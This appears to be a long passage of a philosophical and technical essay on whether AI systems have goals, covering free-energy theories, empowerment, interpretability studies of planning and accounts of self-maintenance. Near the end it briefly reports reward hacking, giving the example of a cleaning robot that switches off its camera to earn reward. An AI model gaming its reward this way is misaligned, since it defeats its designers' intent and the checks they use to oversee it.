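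A steady state is also hard to find for the agent. An agent that fixes a bug, reports success and stops does not keep returning to any set of states. Researchers could restart it on thousands of tasks and count how often each state occurs, but the counts would depend heavily on which tasks people sent. If most people wanted help with spreadsheets, states involving spreadsheets would have low surprisal, and by Friston's definition they would be among the agent's goals. We could not learn from this whether the agent would look for a way around a safeguard.

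Free energy has a literal use in machine learning. Engineers train some networks with $F$ itself as the loss, so gradient descent lowers it. A designer can also build an agent around an explicit generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. The agent uses this model to choose actions, and may score plans by a related quantity called expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues exempt such agents from their critique because the designer assumes the inference from the start instead of deriving it from persistence. We can check that such an agent has a model by reading its code. An ordinary language model has no comparable code, so anyone who thinks it contains a generative model of the world has to find evidence in its activations or behaviour.

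## Attributing a model that looks ahead

Flames, beads on springs and payroll programs can all be made to fit the free-energy description, and some free-energy theorists agree that it is too broad to define agents. In 2024 they proposed that a system is an agent in the full sense only if its generative model predicts the future outcomes of each of its possible actions and compares them.

They call this reach "temporal thickness", or depth. A cooling cup of tea has none, because how fast it cools depends only on how much warmer than the room it is now. The person about to drink it can wait, take a careful sip or add cold milk, and she chooses based on what she expects to happen. The theorists offer this as an improvement on Mayr, who asked whether a program guides a process. They ask whether the system also models the consequences of acting. Natural selection doesn't anticipate anything, so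 it is in the same class as the tea. People therefore have goals, while the weather has them only in the thin sense in which tea "seeks" room temperature.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, defines agency by the same ability to model the consequences of one's actions. A functional kind is a category, such as clocks, whose members do the same thing but may be made of different materials. The definition therefore covers artificial systems as well as animals.

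This criterion is much better than Friston's general principle at excluding systems that aren't goal-directed. The marble and the thermostat fail because neither represents an action that it doesn't take. A weather-forecasting computer also fails, because it predicts the weather ten days ahead but has no actions of its own to compare. Bacteria probably fail too, because they adjust their swimming by comparing the food around them now with the food a moment ago. But the criterion may exclude too much. A practised driver who brakes to avoid hitting a child has a goal, but doesn't first imagine what would happen otherwise.

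### Scoring an action before taking it

Variational free energy measures how well a guess fits an observation that has already arrived. To choose an action, an agent needs a score for observations it hasn't made yet, and free-energy theorists use *expected free energy*:

$$G(a)=-\sum_o q(o\mid a)\,\ln p(o)\;-\;I(a)$$

Here $q(o\mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to observation $o$ if it takes action $a$. A second set of probabilities, $p(o)$, represents the agent's preferences and is high for the observations it wants. The sum is the expected loss from the action. $I(a)$ is the expected information gain, meaning how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state of the world. Lower $G$ is better, so an agent may choose an action with a high expected loss if it expects to learn enough from it.

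*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains that the prior probability of a policy depends on its expected free energy, $G$. This probability is usually proportional to $e^{-G}$. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) explains that the agent scores a plan with several steps by adding up the expected free energy of each step.

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Friston co-wrote, describes a maze that makes a good worked example. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and each arm is equally likely to hold the cheese. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue, where an arrow points to the cheese. An agent that enters either arm can't leave, so it keeps observing whatever it found there.

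Suppose the agent's preferences are 0.64 for cheese, 0.04 for a shock and 0.16 for each of the two arrows. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Its choice between going right and visiting the cue then looks like this, in nats:

| Action | Expected cost | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 3.22 = 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Visit the cue | 1.83 | 0.69 | 1.14 |

The costs are equal, so information decides the matter, and the agent visits the cue two times in three.

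The zero in the table depends on how Wilson and colleagues define the hidden states. They treat the trap as a single state that yields cheese or a shock with equal probability. But the outcome is drawn only once, so an agent that finds cheese there keeps finding it. If we instead take the hidden state to be the cheese's location, going right reveals it as fully as the arrow does. Both actions then score 1.14, and an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to visit the cue.

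Looking two steps ahead breaks the tie. Visiting the cue and then following the arrow scores 1.14 + 0.45 = 1.59, while going right and staying there scores 1.14 + 1.83 = 2.97. Temporal depth makes this comparison possible, but Wilson and colleagues limited their agent to one step to show that it would seek information for its own sake.

Expected free energy also solves the problem of the commuter whose usual state is a traffic jam, because it separates preferences from predictions. An agent can therefore want something that rarely happens. In these simulations, though, the researchers specify the preferences themselves rather than deriving them from the agent's physics.

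The physics also doesn't require anyone to use expected free energy as the score. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that standard approximation methods can predict an agent's future sensations without it. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), any reinforcement-learning algorithm that meets the framework's descriptive assumptions can in theory be rewritten as active inference, the name for perception and action that minimise free energy. So describing a system in these terms doesn't show that it compares futures.

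### Empowerment

Wilson and colleagues want a number for agency, and they use *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe next:

$$\text{empowerment}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

$I(A;O)$ is the mutual information between the action and the next observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. We can think of this maximum as the most information, in bits, that the agent could send to its own senses by choosing one action.

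At the start of the maze, going left and going right each lead to cheese or a shock with even odds, so they count as one action. Going to the cue counts as a second, so empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. In a trap, every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0. After the cue, the three actions lead to cheese, a shock and the arrow again, so empowerment rises to $\log_2 3\approx 1.585$ bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three cases intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

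But the three scores belong to one agent in three places. Its preferences and way of choosing stay the same when it is stuck in a trap, so the score describes its situation. Empowerment also ignores how the agent chooses. A program that prints random letters and reads them back wants nothing, yet it has 4.7 bits of control over what it reads, far more than the agent in the maze. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that takes preferences into account, but it gives an agent that loves cheese a score of 0 throughout, because there is always only one thing that agent will do.

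The score also depends on how the observations are described. In a standard software version of the maze, which also reports the agent's position, there are 24 possible observations, and empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Wilson and colleagues designed a smaller maze partly for this reason. Anyone measuring the empowerment of a language-model agent would face the same choice of description on a much larger scale, since almost any two commands produce different text.

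Their definition of agency requires more than empowerment. An agent's actions must come from its beliefs and desires and follow rationally from them, and an observer must be able to explain the actions by those beliefs and desires. An active inference agent meets all three conditions because its designer has labelled its beliefs and preferences, but trained networks and cells have no such labels.

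### When do states count as beliefs?

For mathematicians, this question becomes when we may treat a machine's internal states as beliefs at all. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a precise answer. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the world has a hidden state, actions can change that state, and the reward for each action depends on it. The machine has an internal state $m$, receives inputs, and produces an output $\omega(m)$.

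To interpret the machine, we choose a POMDP and a map $\psi$ that assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. Whenever an input moves the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the belief $\psi(m')$ must be exactly what Bayes' theorem gives when we update $\psi(m)$ on that input. The output must also be the best action for the belief:

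$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that earns the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

A simple counter satisfies this. Its state is a whole number $n$, which starts at 0. The input R adds 1 and the input L subtracts 1. The machine outputs "right" if $n$ is above 0 and "left" otherwise. Now suppose that food lies on the left or the right, that each input points to the correct side 80% of the time, and that naming the correct side earns a point. We interpret $n$ as the belief that the food is on the right with probability

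$$\psi(n)=\frac{4^n}{4^n+1}$$

This is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after one R and 0.94 after two. By Bayes' theorem, an R should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and adding 1 to $n$ does that. The machine always outputs the likelier side, which is the best answer, except when $n$ is 0 and both sides are equally good. So the counter qualifies as an agent looking for food.

The same counter could hang over a shop door, adding 1 when a customer enters, subtracting 1 when one leaves, and lighting a lamp while anyone is inside. The interpretation about food would still be consistent, because consistency depends only on the machine itself. Biehl and Virgo intend this, since they want to allow for agents that reason correctly from a false picture of the world, whereas work on the free energy principle usually derives the agent's model from its actual environment. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive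 processing* (2025) takes the more demanding view that an agent whose model is wrong enough can't lower its free energy to a satisfactory level until it gets a better model.

We can also interpret the counter as having the opposite goal. Suppose the inputs point to the wrong side 80% of the time and the counter earns points for naming the side *without* food. After two Rs, it "believes" with probability 0.94 that the food is on the left, and it outputs "right" to avoid it. Both interpretations fit every possible sequence of inputs. We can't use the definition to decide whether the counter seeks food or avoids it, so the definition fails the requirement of prediction.

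Any deterministic machine of this type also has a trivial interpretation, in which the hidden world is a copy of the machine's own state and the machine is rewarded for the output it would produce anyway. Biehl and Virgo don't exclude such cases. They call the *pair* of a machine and a problem an agent, so a claim of agency is always relative to a stated problem.

#### Foresight in a threshold

Their main example shows that optimal action doesn't require the machine to look ahead. It comes from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The world is in condition 1 or 2, and $m$ is the probability of condition 1. On average, output 1 has an immediate cost of $8m-4$ and output 2 of $3m-3$, where a negative cost is a gain. (Biehl and Virgo list these numbers as rewards, but the machine's rule is optimal only if they are costs, which is what Sondik's paper is about.)

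A short-sighted machine would choose output 1 whenever $m$ is below 0.2, because that output is then better in the short term. The optimal machine switches at 0.1188, because its choice also affects later events and observations. This threshold takes the whole future into account, but at each step the machine only updates $m$ and compares it with that fixed number. Sondik had already compared the possible futures when calculating the threshold. Training could leave a similar threshold in a neural network, which would then act with foresight without having a model of what its actions lead to. The network would satisfy Biehl and Virgo's definition but fail the test of temporal depth.

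Their definition is strict in another way, because it allows only exact Bayesian updating. Few trained networks would pass with any interesting interpretation.

### Every system has some interpretation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is far more than an experimenter ever learns. The theorist looks for an imagined environment, with a success signal, in which no other behaviour would be more likely than the system's to succeed at least once. This environment serves as both the system's beliefs and its goal.

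They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. So they also ask when a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal one for some environment, and find that this holds whenever the behaviour is deterministic. As with the twitching creature's utility function, but now with beliefs added, we can always imagine an environment in which success becomes impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it does.

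McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether behaviour could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. A language model that always outputs the most likely next fragment is deterministic, so it is uniquely optimal for some goal, even if its weights are random.

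In this framework, an ideal agent updates its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded, regardless of how likely an outside observer thinks success is. Suppose a castaway has thrown a message in a bottle into the sea, and it has a 90% chance of bringing rescue. When planning the next signal, the castaway should still assume that the bottle failed, because the next signal makes a difference only if it did. The beliefs we attribute to such an agent therefore contain part of its goal, so we can't read them as a neutral picture of the world.

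McGregor and colleagues say they don't yet have a way to tell good interpretations from useless ones, but they suspect the answer lies in limited resources. Suppose a driver passes two identical turnings, lives down the second and can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he takes the wrong road, and if he never turns, he misses his own. Without memory, his only optimal strategy is to turn with probability ½ each time, which gets him home one time in four. Limits on memory therefore change which behaviours a goal can explain. This direction seems promising because if an interpretation has to fit a system's actual memory, we can't add a new belief for every situation. But it also requires looking inside the system.

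### Are language models passive?

In 2023 the most common objection to attributing goals to language models was that they only predict text. Giovanni Pezzulo and others argued that living things learn their generative models by acting on the world for a purpose, whereas generative AI learns passively from data. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, replied that the difference was one of degree. They regarded a model's outputs as actions, since people follow its plans, other software uses its text, and some of that text ends up in later training data. The models lacked a quick way to perceive the results. New versions appeared about once a year, and little of what a model had done in the meantime affected the training of the next version.

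Kulveit and colleagues predicted that closing this loop would make models more agentic, and that the models would learn to change the world to match their predictions. The loop is now much tighter, because a coding agent sees the results of its edits, and reinforcement learning can adjust its weights according to how such attempts turn out. So "passive" is a poor description of these systems. It is less clear whether the mechanism they proposed is at work. A coding agent does change files until the tests pass, but training that rewarded passing tests explains this without any drive to make predictions come true. A better experiment would be to give a model trained only to predict text a way to act, and see whether it steers events toward what it predicts well.

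A language model's predictions still serve a different purpose from an organism's. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* points out that a language model predicts from the preceding text and the statistics of language. An organism's predictions must also fit future sensations typical of its steady state, such as a normal body temperature. Reinforcement learning gives a model something like a preference, but the model's survival doesn't depend on it.

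### A network that plans its moves

The criterion of temporal depth is at least testable, because researchers can look inside a network for signs that it compares futures. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network trained for 250 million moves without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

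Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the 32 values that a layer holds for that square. Both did far better than similar probes that used only the board.

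When the researchers drew the decoded directions on the board, the directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first drew a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, though the evidence consists of selected examples. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers also made the network wait five moves before acting, and the decoded plan became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

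A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They designed 200 levels where the player had a short and a long route, and 200 where a box did. By default the network takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the appropriate square. The table shows the share of levels that the network then solved by the long route, alongside the share when they added random directions of similar size instead.

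| Layer changed | Player's route | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied a lot between sets of directions, but the overall difference is large. The ability to benefit from extra thinking time also appeared at about the same point in training as the decodable plans.

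The probes give much better evidence than a consistent interpretation does. We attributed beliefs about food to the counter using a formula that we could replace with its opposite. The probes use a few numbers fitted to some games to predict what the network will do in others. Changing the values they pick out also changes the route as expected, and the plans appeared even in levels with more boxes than the training levels had. A trivial interpretation can match any behaviour after the fact, but we couldn't use it to work out which values to change to send a box the long way round.

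### Planning a word in advance

Language models write one fragment at a time, so any plan for later words has to be in their internal values. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break Haiku's activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed such a feature and activated one for another word, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. Making the same change at other positions in the text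 had no effect.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. They explain that predicting future words from a model's activity is not enough to show planning, because a probe could do the same for a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and writing that sequence takes no planning.

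Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Inside it, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. The effect was far weaker when the researchers kept all the other features fixed, so the planned word influences the article mainly through intermediate steps.

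The same models did little long-range planning in verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time. They often selected the rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive about planning and describes circuits like Haiku's in other models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a plan can be read from places where changing it alters the output, and cites a finding that most open models of up to 30 billion weights keep the active plan at the last word of the line.

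How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about a model's later choices was contained in the computation before its first output. This amount fell steadily for choices further ahead when the model produced text that followed a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high when it had to find long paths through a network of points. The experiments used small models and short outputs, so they don't rule out that the largest current models plan further ahead.

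### How much of this is physics?

Bush and colleagues needed a hypothesis about what the network might represent, a way to read that representation, and a way to change it. They did not need to measure heat, find a Markov blanket or calculate a free energy. The free-energy theorists deserve credit for saying that an agent compares the consequences of its actions, but psychologists and engineers had long described planning in similar terms. To check whether a system makes this comparison, we have to find the computation that does it.

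Physics still constrains the answer. The values the researchers changed are physical states of a machine, and the resulting change in the route is a physical effect. So it is more than a convenient way of speaking to say that the Sokoban network plans. But physics doesn't determine which of the machine's many states to group together as "push this box left". The researchers chose those categories because they know the game, and the experiments showed that the choice was a good one.

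Finding a plan also doesn't settle what goal the plan serves. In Sokoban, the targets are marked on the board, and the decoded paths lead to them. But a plan decoded from the coin-collecting agent during its training might have shown a clear path to the right-hand end of the level without showing whether the agent was heading for the coin or the wall, since both were there.

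## Self-maintenance and purposes of a system's own

The plans inside the Sokoban network lead to the targets because people rewarded it for getting boxes there, so one could say the goal belongs to those people. Many philosophers and biologists take this view of machines in general, and contrast them with a bacterium, which will starve if it stops finding food. They argue that only systems that must act to keep existing have goals of their own. A network that gains and loses nothing by solving a puzzle would then have no goal of its own, however well it plans.

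### A cell, a flame and a thermostat

A system has organisational closure if its parts produce the conditions for one another's existence. In a cell, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. The genes carry instructions for the machinery that reads genes. The cell still needs food from outside, but it makes the parts that control its own chemistry.

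A system is precarious if it would fall apart if its own activity stopped. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that each controlling part of a cell works only for a limited period, and that other processes have to replace it before it fails.

A candle flame is precarious. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the burning vapour supplies more heat, and the rising air draws in oxygen. If we interrupt this process for a second or two, the flame goes out. The flame therefore maintains some of the conditions it needs, but it burns away the wick that guides the wax upward instead of rebuilding it.

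A thermostat has neither property. Its sensor, switch and wiring don't make or repair one another, and a thermostat left in a drawer for ten years will probably still work.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, add that flames can start spontaneously, while every organism comes from an earlier organism. Descent from an earlier organism can't be a strict requirement, since the first cells had no parent cells.

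### From staying alive to acting

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency. The first is individuality: the system's own activity, rather than an observer, must set the boundary between it and its surroundings. The second is asymmetry, which requires the system to be a source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets this condition, but one that drifts there on a current doesn't. The third is normativity, which requires the system to act by a standard of its own that it can fail to meet. In a summary that Soto and Sonnenschein quote, Barandiaran and his colleagues describe an agent as "a system doing something by itself according to its own goals or norms".

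A coding agent arguably meets the condition of asymmetry, because it changes files that would otherwise have stayed the same. It is more doubtful that it meets the other two conditions. Nothing it does determines whether the agent is the model alone or also includes its editor and notes, and the standard it works to usually comes from a user.

López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other writers often run together.

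| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuilds the parts that keep it going | A hurricane, whose order depends on a flow of energy |
| Goal-directedness | Responds to disturbances in ways that favour its survival | A marble settling in a bowl, or a thermostat that someone has set |
| Agency | Uses its own internal organisation to act ahead of events | Fixed feedback |
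| Open-endedness | Gains new senses, actions or standards | Learning that only adjusts existing settings |

These conditions successfully exclude the marble, which merely relaxes to equilibrium, and the thermostat, whose goal comes from outside. Current AI systems also fail to meet the conditions, since they neither maintain themselves nor build the parts that give their signals meaning. But the conditions don't require living matter, and López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a synthetic system could meet them. Soto and Sonnenschein are more pessimistic because they think that what an organism does is inseparable from its particular materials, whereas software can run on many kinds of hardware.

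López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose six signatures to measure.

| Signature | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Semantic closure | The share of its interpreting parts that the system makes or maintains |
| Measurement–control complementarity | How well sensing predicts later action, and action predicts later sensing |
| Anticipatory modulation | Whether internal variables help predict future survival, and whether disrupting them harms the actions that support it |
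| Affordance reconstruction | How often the system gains a useful new link between sensing and acting |
| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether it keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed description could generate |
| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | Skill gained for a given cost in data, energy, time and development, while the system stays viable |

"Interpreting parts" are those that turn a signal into a response, such as the receptors a bacterium uses to detect sugar. The index of semantic closure is

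$$\text{SCI}=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,m_i\,f_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

where $W_i$ is how much part $i$ matters to survival. The factor $m_i$ is 1 if the system itself maintains the part and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the response. A thermostat scores 0 because a factory made its sensor and switch. Suppose a coding agent's weights count for 0.8 and the software that carries out its commands for 0.2. If the agent maintained that software but not its weights, it would score 0.2. If we counted the company's engineers as part of the system, it would score 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore ask researchers to state the boundary in advance and repeat the analysis with others.

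They don't consider any single signature sufficient, and they have not yet measured the full set in any system. They say the measures would be too permissive if polymer bubbles that grow and multiply, which chemists have made, scored as strongly agentive.

The test for anticipatory modulation resembles what Bush and colleagues did when they decoded a plan in the Sokoban network and then altered it. But this signature concerns survival, and solving a level doesn't help keep the network in existence. A researcher would have to decide what survival means for the network before calculating a score.

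### Information that keeps a system going

Before criticizing England's bound, Kolchinsky worked with the physicist David Wolpert on a more general way to connect survival with information. Their 2018 paper, *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, defines *semantic information* as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to persist. To quantify it, they choose a measure of viability, scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, and see how much viability falls.

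They illustrate the test with rocks, hurricanes and birds that store food. If we swap rocks between fields, they will be in much the same condition a year later. If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean, they will be about as strong after an hour. But if we move the birds to other forests, their memories of where they hid food will be useless, and more of them will die. Hurricanes and birds both need a constant supply of energy, so the test distinguishes systems that use information to survive from systems that merely dissipate energy. It also excludes the marble, which lasts equally well wherever we put it.

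For their main measure of viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

$$V=\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$ at the end of the chosen period. $V$ is low when the system could be in a great many states. One estimate is that for every living arrangement of a bacterium's atoms there are about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements, so a bacterium that could be in almost any of them is almost certainly dead. The value of the information is then

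$$\Delta V=V_{\text{actual}}-V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

But a system can keep its entropy low without surviving. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros could keep a high score. They also discuss a simpler measure, the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself, but this requires someone to list those states.

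### Finding food in five places

Their worked example is a simulated forager in a row of five places. It starts in the middle, at place 3, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The forager has a target, moves toward it, and eats if it comes within one place of the food. If it doesn't eat for five steps, it dies.

We can work through the example with the simpler measure, the chance of survival. With an accurate target, the forager always survives. If we scramble the correlation completely, the target is equally likely to be any place, wherever the food is. Food in places 2, 3 or 4, which covers 60% of cases, is within reach whatever the target. Food at either end is within reach only if the target is that end or the place next to it, a chance of 2 in 5. Survival therefore falls to $0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.76$.

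We can also scramble just part of the information by grouping places so that the forager's target depends only on which group contains the food.

| What the forager can tell apart | Information in bits | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| All five places | 2.32 | 100% |
| Place 1, places 2 to 4, place 5 | 1.37 | 100% |
| Places 1 and 2, places 3 to 5 | 0.97 | 93% |
| Nothing | 0 | 76% |

The second row keeps the least information that leaves survival unchanged, so the forager has 1.37 bits of semantic information. The other 0.95 bits distinguish between places 2, 3 and 4, which makes no difference to whether it eats.

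Kolchinsky and Wolpert get the same 1.37 bits using entropy. They assign a dead forager 100 extra bits of entropy because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. A 24% chance of death would add 24 bits on average. In their full simulation, where food occasionally spoils, the information has a value of 22.1 bits. By the laws of thermodynamics, acquiring 2.32 bits of information takes at least enough work to lower the forager's entropy by 2.32 bits. The information's value is about 9.5 times that minimum.

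Kolchinsky and Wolpert then reversed the forager's behaviour, so that it moved away from its target. This forager also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is −13.7 bits, because it would live longer if it were misinformed. They regard it as an advantage of their definition that a system can use information in a way that harms itself.

But it also shows that the measure can't identify a system's goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system counts as more of an autonomous agent the more semantic information it has, but they leave open whether to use the amount of that information or its value. The food-seeker and the food-avoider are equally agents if we use the amount, but the avoider scores lower than a rock if we use the value, even though it avoids food as reliably as the seeker finds it.

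### A forager in a richer world

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a forager that burns fuel as it moves over a surface. When food comes within a distance $R$, the forager turns toward it and moves in a straight line until it is within a smaller distance $r$ and can eat. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

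They scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor that gives the food's direction, and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. A little noise hardly mattered, but past a threshold the expected lifetime fell sharply. The threshold comes from geometry. If food is at distance $R$ and the forager's heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$, it will pass the food at a distance of $R\sin\theta$, so it can still eat if that distance is no more than its reach, $r$. For a forager that can reach half as far as it can sense, the largest safe error is 30 degrees on either side. Narrowing the direction to that 60-degree range, a sixth of the circle, takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. Greater accuracy adds little to the forager's expected lifetime.

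The value of the information also depends on how much food there is. Sowinski and colleagues found that a forager with a completely random sensor has an expected lifetime of

$$\frac{\text{initial fuel}/\text{rate of use}}{1-v/v^*}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $v^*$ is a critical speed. At half the critical speed, it lives on average twice as long as its initial fuel would last. Doubling the supply of food halves $v^*$. In a rich enough world, the forager exceeds the critical speed and can live almost indefinitely by bumping into food.

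Scrambling the forager's sensor there would barely reduce its viability, so the information would have almost no value. Yet a forager with a working sensor would still turn toward every piece of food it detected, as it did when food was scarce. If viability determined whether it had a goal, the forager would lose its goal when food became plentiful, even though it steered the same way.

### What would keep a deployed model in existence?

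We could scramble a coding agent's information by giving it files and test results from another agent's task, so that the text looked normal but was about the wrong program. This would be easy to do, but deciding what to measure afterwards is difficult.

| What counts as staying in existence | Effect of scrambling | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| The weights remain in storage | None | Zero, as for a rock |
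| The current session continues | The session usually lasts longer | Negative |
| The company keeps offering the model | Customers leave and the company withdraws it | Large and positive |

The second row gives the strangest result. Suppose an agent normally fixes a bug in 20 steps and then stops, and the operator ends any session after 100 steps. If the agent has the wrong files, it never finishes and runs for all 100 steps. If viability is the length of the session, the wrong files increase the agent's viability, so a competent agent resembles the forager that runs away from food.

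The third row seems more sensible, but a payroll program would get the same result, because a company would soon replace a program that sent it other firms' payslips. In both cases, people keep the system running because it is useful to them. The agent's information would contribute more directly to its survival if the agent had to earn the money for its own servers. But if an operator started paying for them, that more direct contribution would disappear, even though the same weights could go on doing the same work.

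Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that this function is still better than an arbitrary utility function because it applies to every physical system and because nearly any goal requires the system to go on existing. They also suggest choosing the boundary and timescale that give the most semantic information. This seems reasonable for a bacterium, whose membrane and lifespan limit the plausible choices. For a deployed model, it would probably favour the third row, so the result would mainly reflect what customers want.

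### Does motivation need the right hardware?

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that digital systems have a deeper problem than a lack of needs. A digital computer has to suppress the random motion of its parts. If the jostling of electrons could change whether a transistor counts as on or off, the program would crash. In living things, according to Kiefer, these fluctuations help produce action, while structures such as genes and networks of neurons constrain them. Kiefer concludes that real motivation requires a system whose "thermodynamics directly implement its cognitive dynamics", because desire has to generate movement from within, whereas almost any physical trace can store knowledge.

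Kiefer illustrates what digital systems lack with a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on the shape of the letters, so light bulbs could spell it as well as fire. Similarly, a program doesn't depend on the particular electrons that carry it. Kiefer contrasts this with "mortal computation", in which the software can't outlive its hardware. If a mind of this kind can't be copied to another machine, engineers can't easily multiply it or pool what several copies have learned. Making AI systems more capable in these ways would then conflict with giving them real motivation.

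As evidence, Kiefer points to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward when its camera detects no mess may switch off the camera. People do something similar when they take addictive drugs, but they can also change their own drives, usually with sustained effort. Kiefer thinks a simulated agent has no reason to want to change its basic objective, because it would judge every change by that same objective.

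This doesn't describe trained networks very well, because a finished agent need not use or even represent its training reward. The coin-collecting agent ran past the coins it had been rewarded for collecting. Reward hacking does happen, but we can explain it by the behaviour that training reinforced, without referring to the chips' thermodynamics.

It is also hard to derive predictions from the hardware. Language models often choose among outputs using random numbers that software generates. Engineers could get these numbers from thermal noise in a circuit instead, and Kiefer describes a change of this kind as a first step toward mortal computation. The model would still choose each output with the same probability. Kiefer could reply that in living things randomness pervades the whole system, but we would still need to know how that affects the goals a system pursues.

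The account also has trouble ruling systems out. Kiefer treats fire as a minimal form of life and admits that the definition seems to exclude nothing, since the atoms in every computer fluctuate too. Kiefer answers that these atoms don't combine into an agent at the scale of the program. That may be true, but then the account depends mostly on a theory of how small parts form a larger agent, which Kiefer says is arguably in its infancy.

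### Imposed purposes

Shea (2026) takes a more moderate view in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*. Shea grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that others have imposed those purposes on them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. On this view, an AI system that pursues a goal its developers never wanted still doesn't have a purpose of its own.

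Shea doesn't think purposes of one's own require biology. AI systems could come to have them, and Shea sees "tiny hints of that already". Developers could choose instead to build increasingly powerful tools while leaving living things as the only source of purposes.

The physicist Adam Frank, one of Sowinski's co-authors, is more dismissive. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, Frank (2026) borrows a distinction from the biologist Francisco Varela between a "logic of control", used to study a system from outside, and a "logic of autonomy", which belongs to things with a perspective of their own. He says AI "agents" have the wrong logic and so are not agents. But he also says nobody yet knows how to model the logic of autonomy, or what building a system with it would require. If so, it is too early to be confident about which systems lack it.

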